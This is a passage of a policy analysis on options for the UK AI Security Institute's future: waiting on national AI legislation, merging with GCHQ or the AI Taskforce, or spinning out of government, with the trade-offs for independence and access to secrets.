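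When MPs asked Burnham about an AI bill on 30 November, he indicated that international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes G20 members will agree those principles at their November 2027 summit, but accepted that governments might have to act sooner. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government had emphasised the role of existing regulators.

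Ministers have one relevant bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would bring data centres and IT providers under tougher security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would also let the government add further requirements later. Burnham admitted that it does not fully cover the wider problems of AI.

The government has no timetable for a dedicated AI bill. If it waits for the G20 summit, Parliament is very unlikely to pass one before 2028, and the next general election is due by August 2029. A bill that protected AISI's existence would not need international agreement, so ministers could introduce it sooner, but they have not said they will.

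### Joining the security agencies or the AI Taskforce

AISI could become part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that already contains the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's researchers would get easier access to secret information about how hostile states use AI, and would benefit from GCHQ's long relationship with American intelligence. That relationship might have eased the American security worries of September 2026, but not the objection that the companies were American.

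AISI would probably find it harder to recruit as part of GCHQ, which normally hires only British citizens and puts them through lengthy vetting. AISI has been more flexible about nationality. Secrecy could also deter the many academics who want to publish their work. Supporters of a merger can point to the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives public advice although it is part of GCHQ. But the centre deals only with cyber security, and AISI's research on alignment or society's resilience to AI would fit less comfortably within GCHQ.

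Companies might object too, because a firm that trusts a research institute with an unreleased model may not trust an intelligence agency with it. When AISI finds a weakness, the developer expects help fixing it. GCHQ protects British systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it sometimes has a reason to keep a weakness secret and exploit it.

A merger with Burnham's AI Taskforce would be less drastic, because both bodies are already at the centre of government. The prime minister would get advice on AI from one organisation, and the testers could more easily influence which models the civil service buys.

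The Taskforce's main job, however, is to spread the use of AI. If a test suggested that a popular product was unsafe, the same managers would have to weigh the warning against their own targets. The government could promise to protect the testing team's budget and its right to publish, but a later minister could easily drop that promise. Ministers tried combining safety testing with promoting AI in 2023 and separated them within months.

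### Leaving government

AISI could also leave government, as the Behavioural Insights Team did in 2014, when the team's staff, a charity and the state became its joint owners. No prime minister could then reorganise it. It could pay specialists closer to what AI companies offer and keep them for longer than two years. AISI would also have customers if the assurance industry grows as Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope.

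A spun-out institute would lose much of its access to the classified information that its weapons tests rely on. Private contractors can get security clearance, but officials would probably share less with a company that also worked for foreign governments.

Ministers broke up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency in 2001. Its most sensitive work stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which now works with AISI. The rest became a company, QinetiQ, which the government later sold. AISI could be split in a similar way. A company would develop Inspect and offer assurance services, and a smaller team inside government would carry out the secret tests. That team would then have to manage without many of the engineers who build its tools.

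A company would also have less standing with other governments. AISI's staff can negotiate with their American counterparts as British officials, and Burnham has offered their expertise to countries that might join his Manchester Compact. Those countries might hesitate to adopt standards written by a firm that hoped to sell them testing services. The firm's warnings about fast-moving AI would be less persuasive for the same reason.

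The hardest problem for a spun-out institute would be finding clients that did not compromise its independence. The most obvious customers for tests of unreleased models are their developers. If it needed their fees, it would have a reason to go easy on them, as credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own products. Developers could also restrict what it published, as Byrne complained that Anthropic had done to an outside evaluator.

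A government grant could replace the developers' fees, and a charity could spend it without having to satisfy shareholders. But the charity would again depend on ministers, who could end its work by not renewing the grant.
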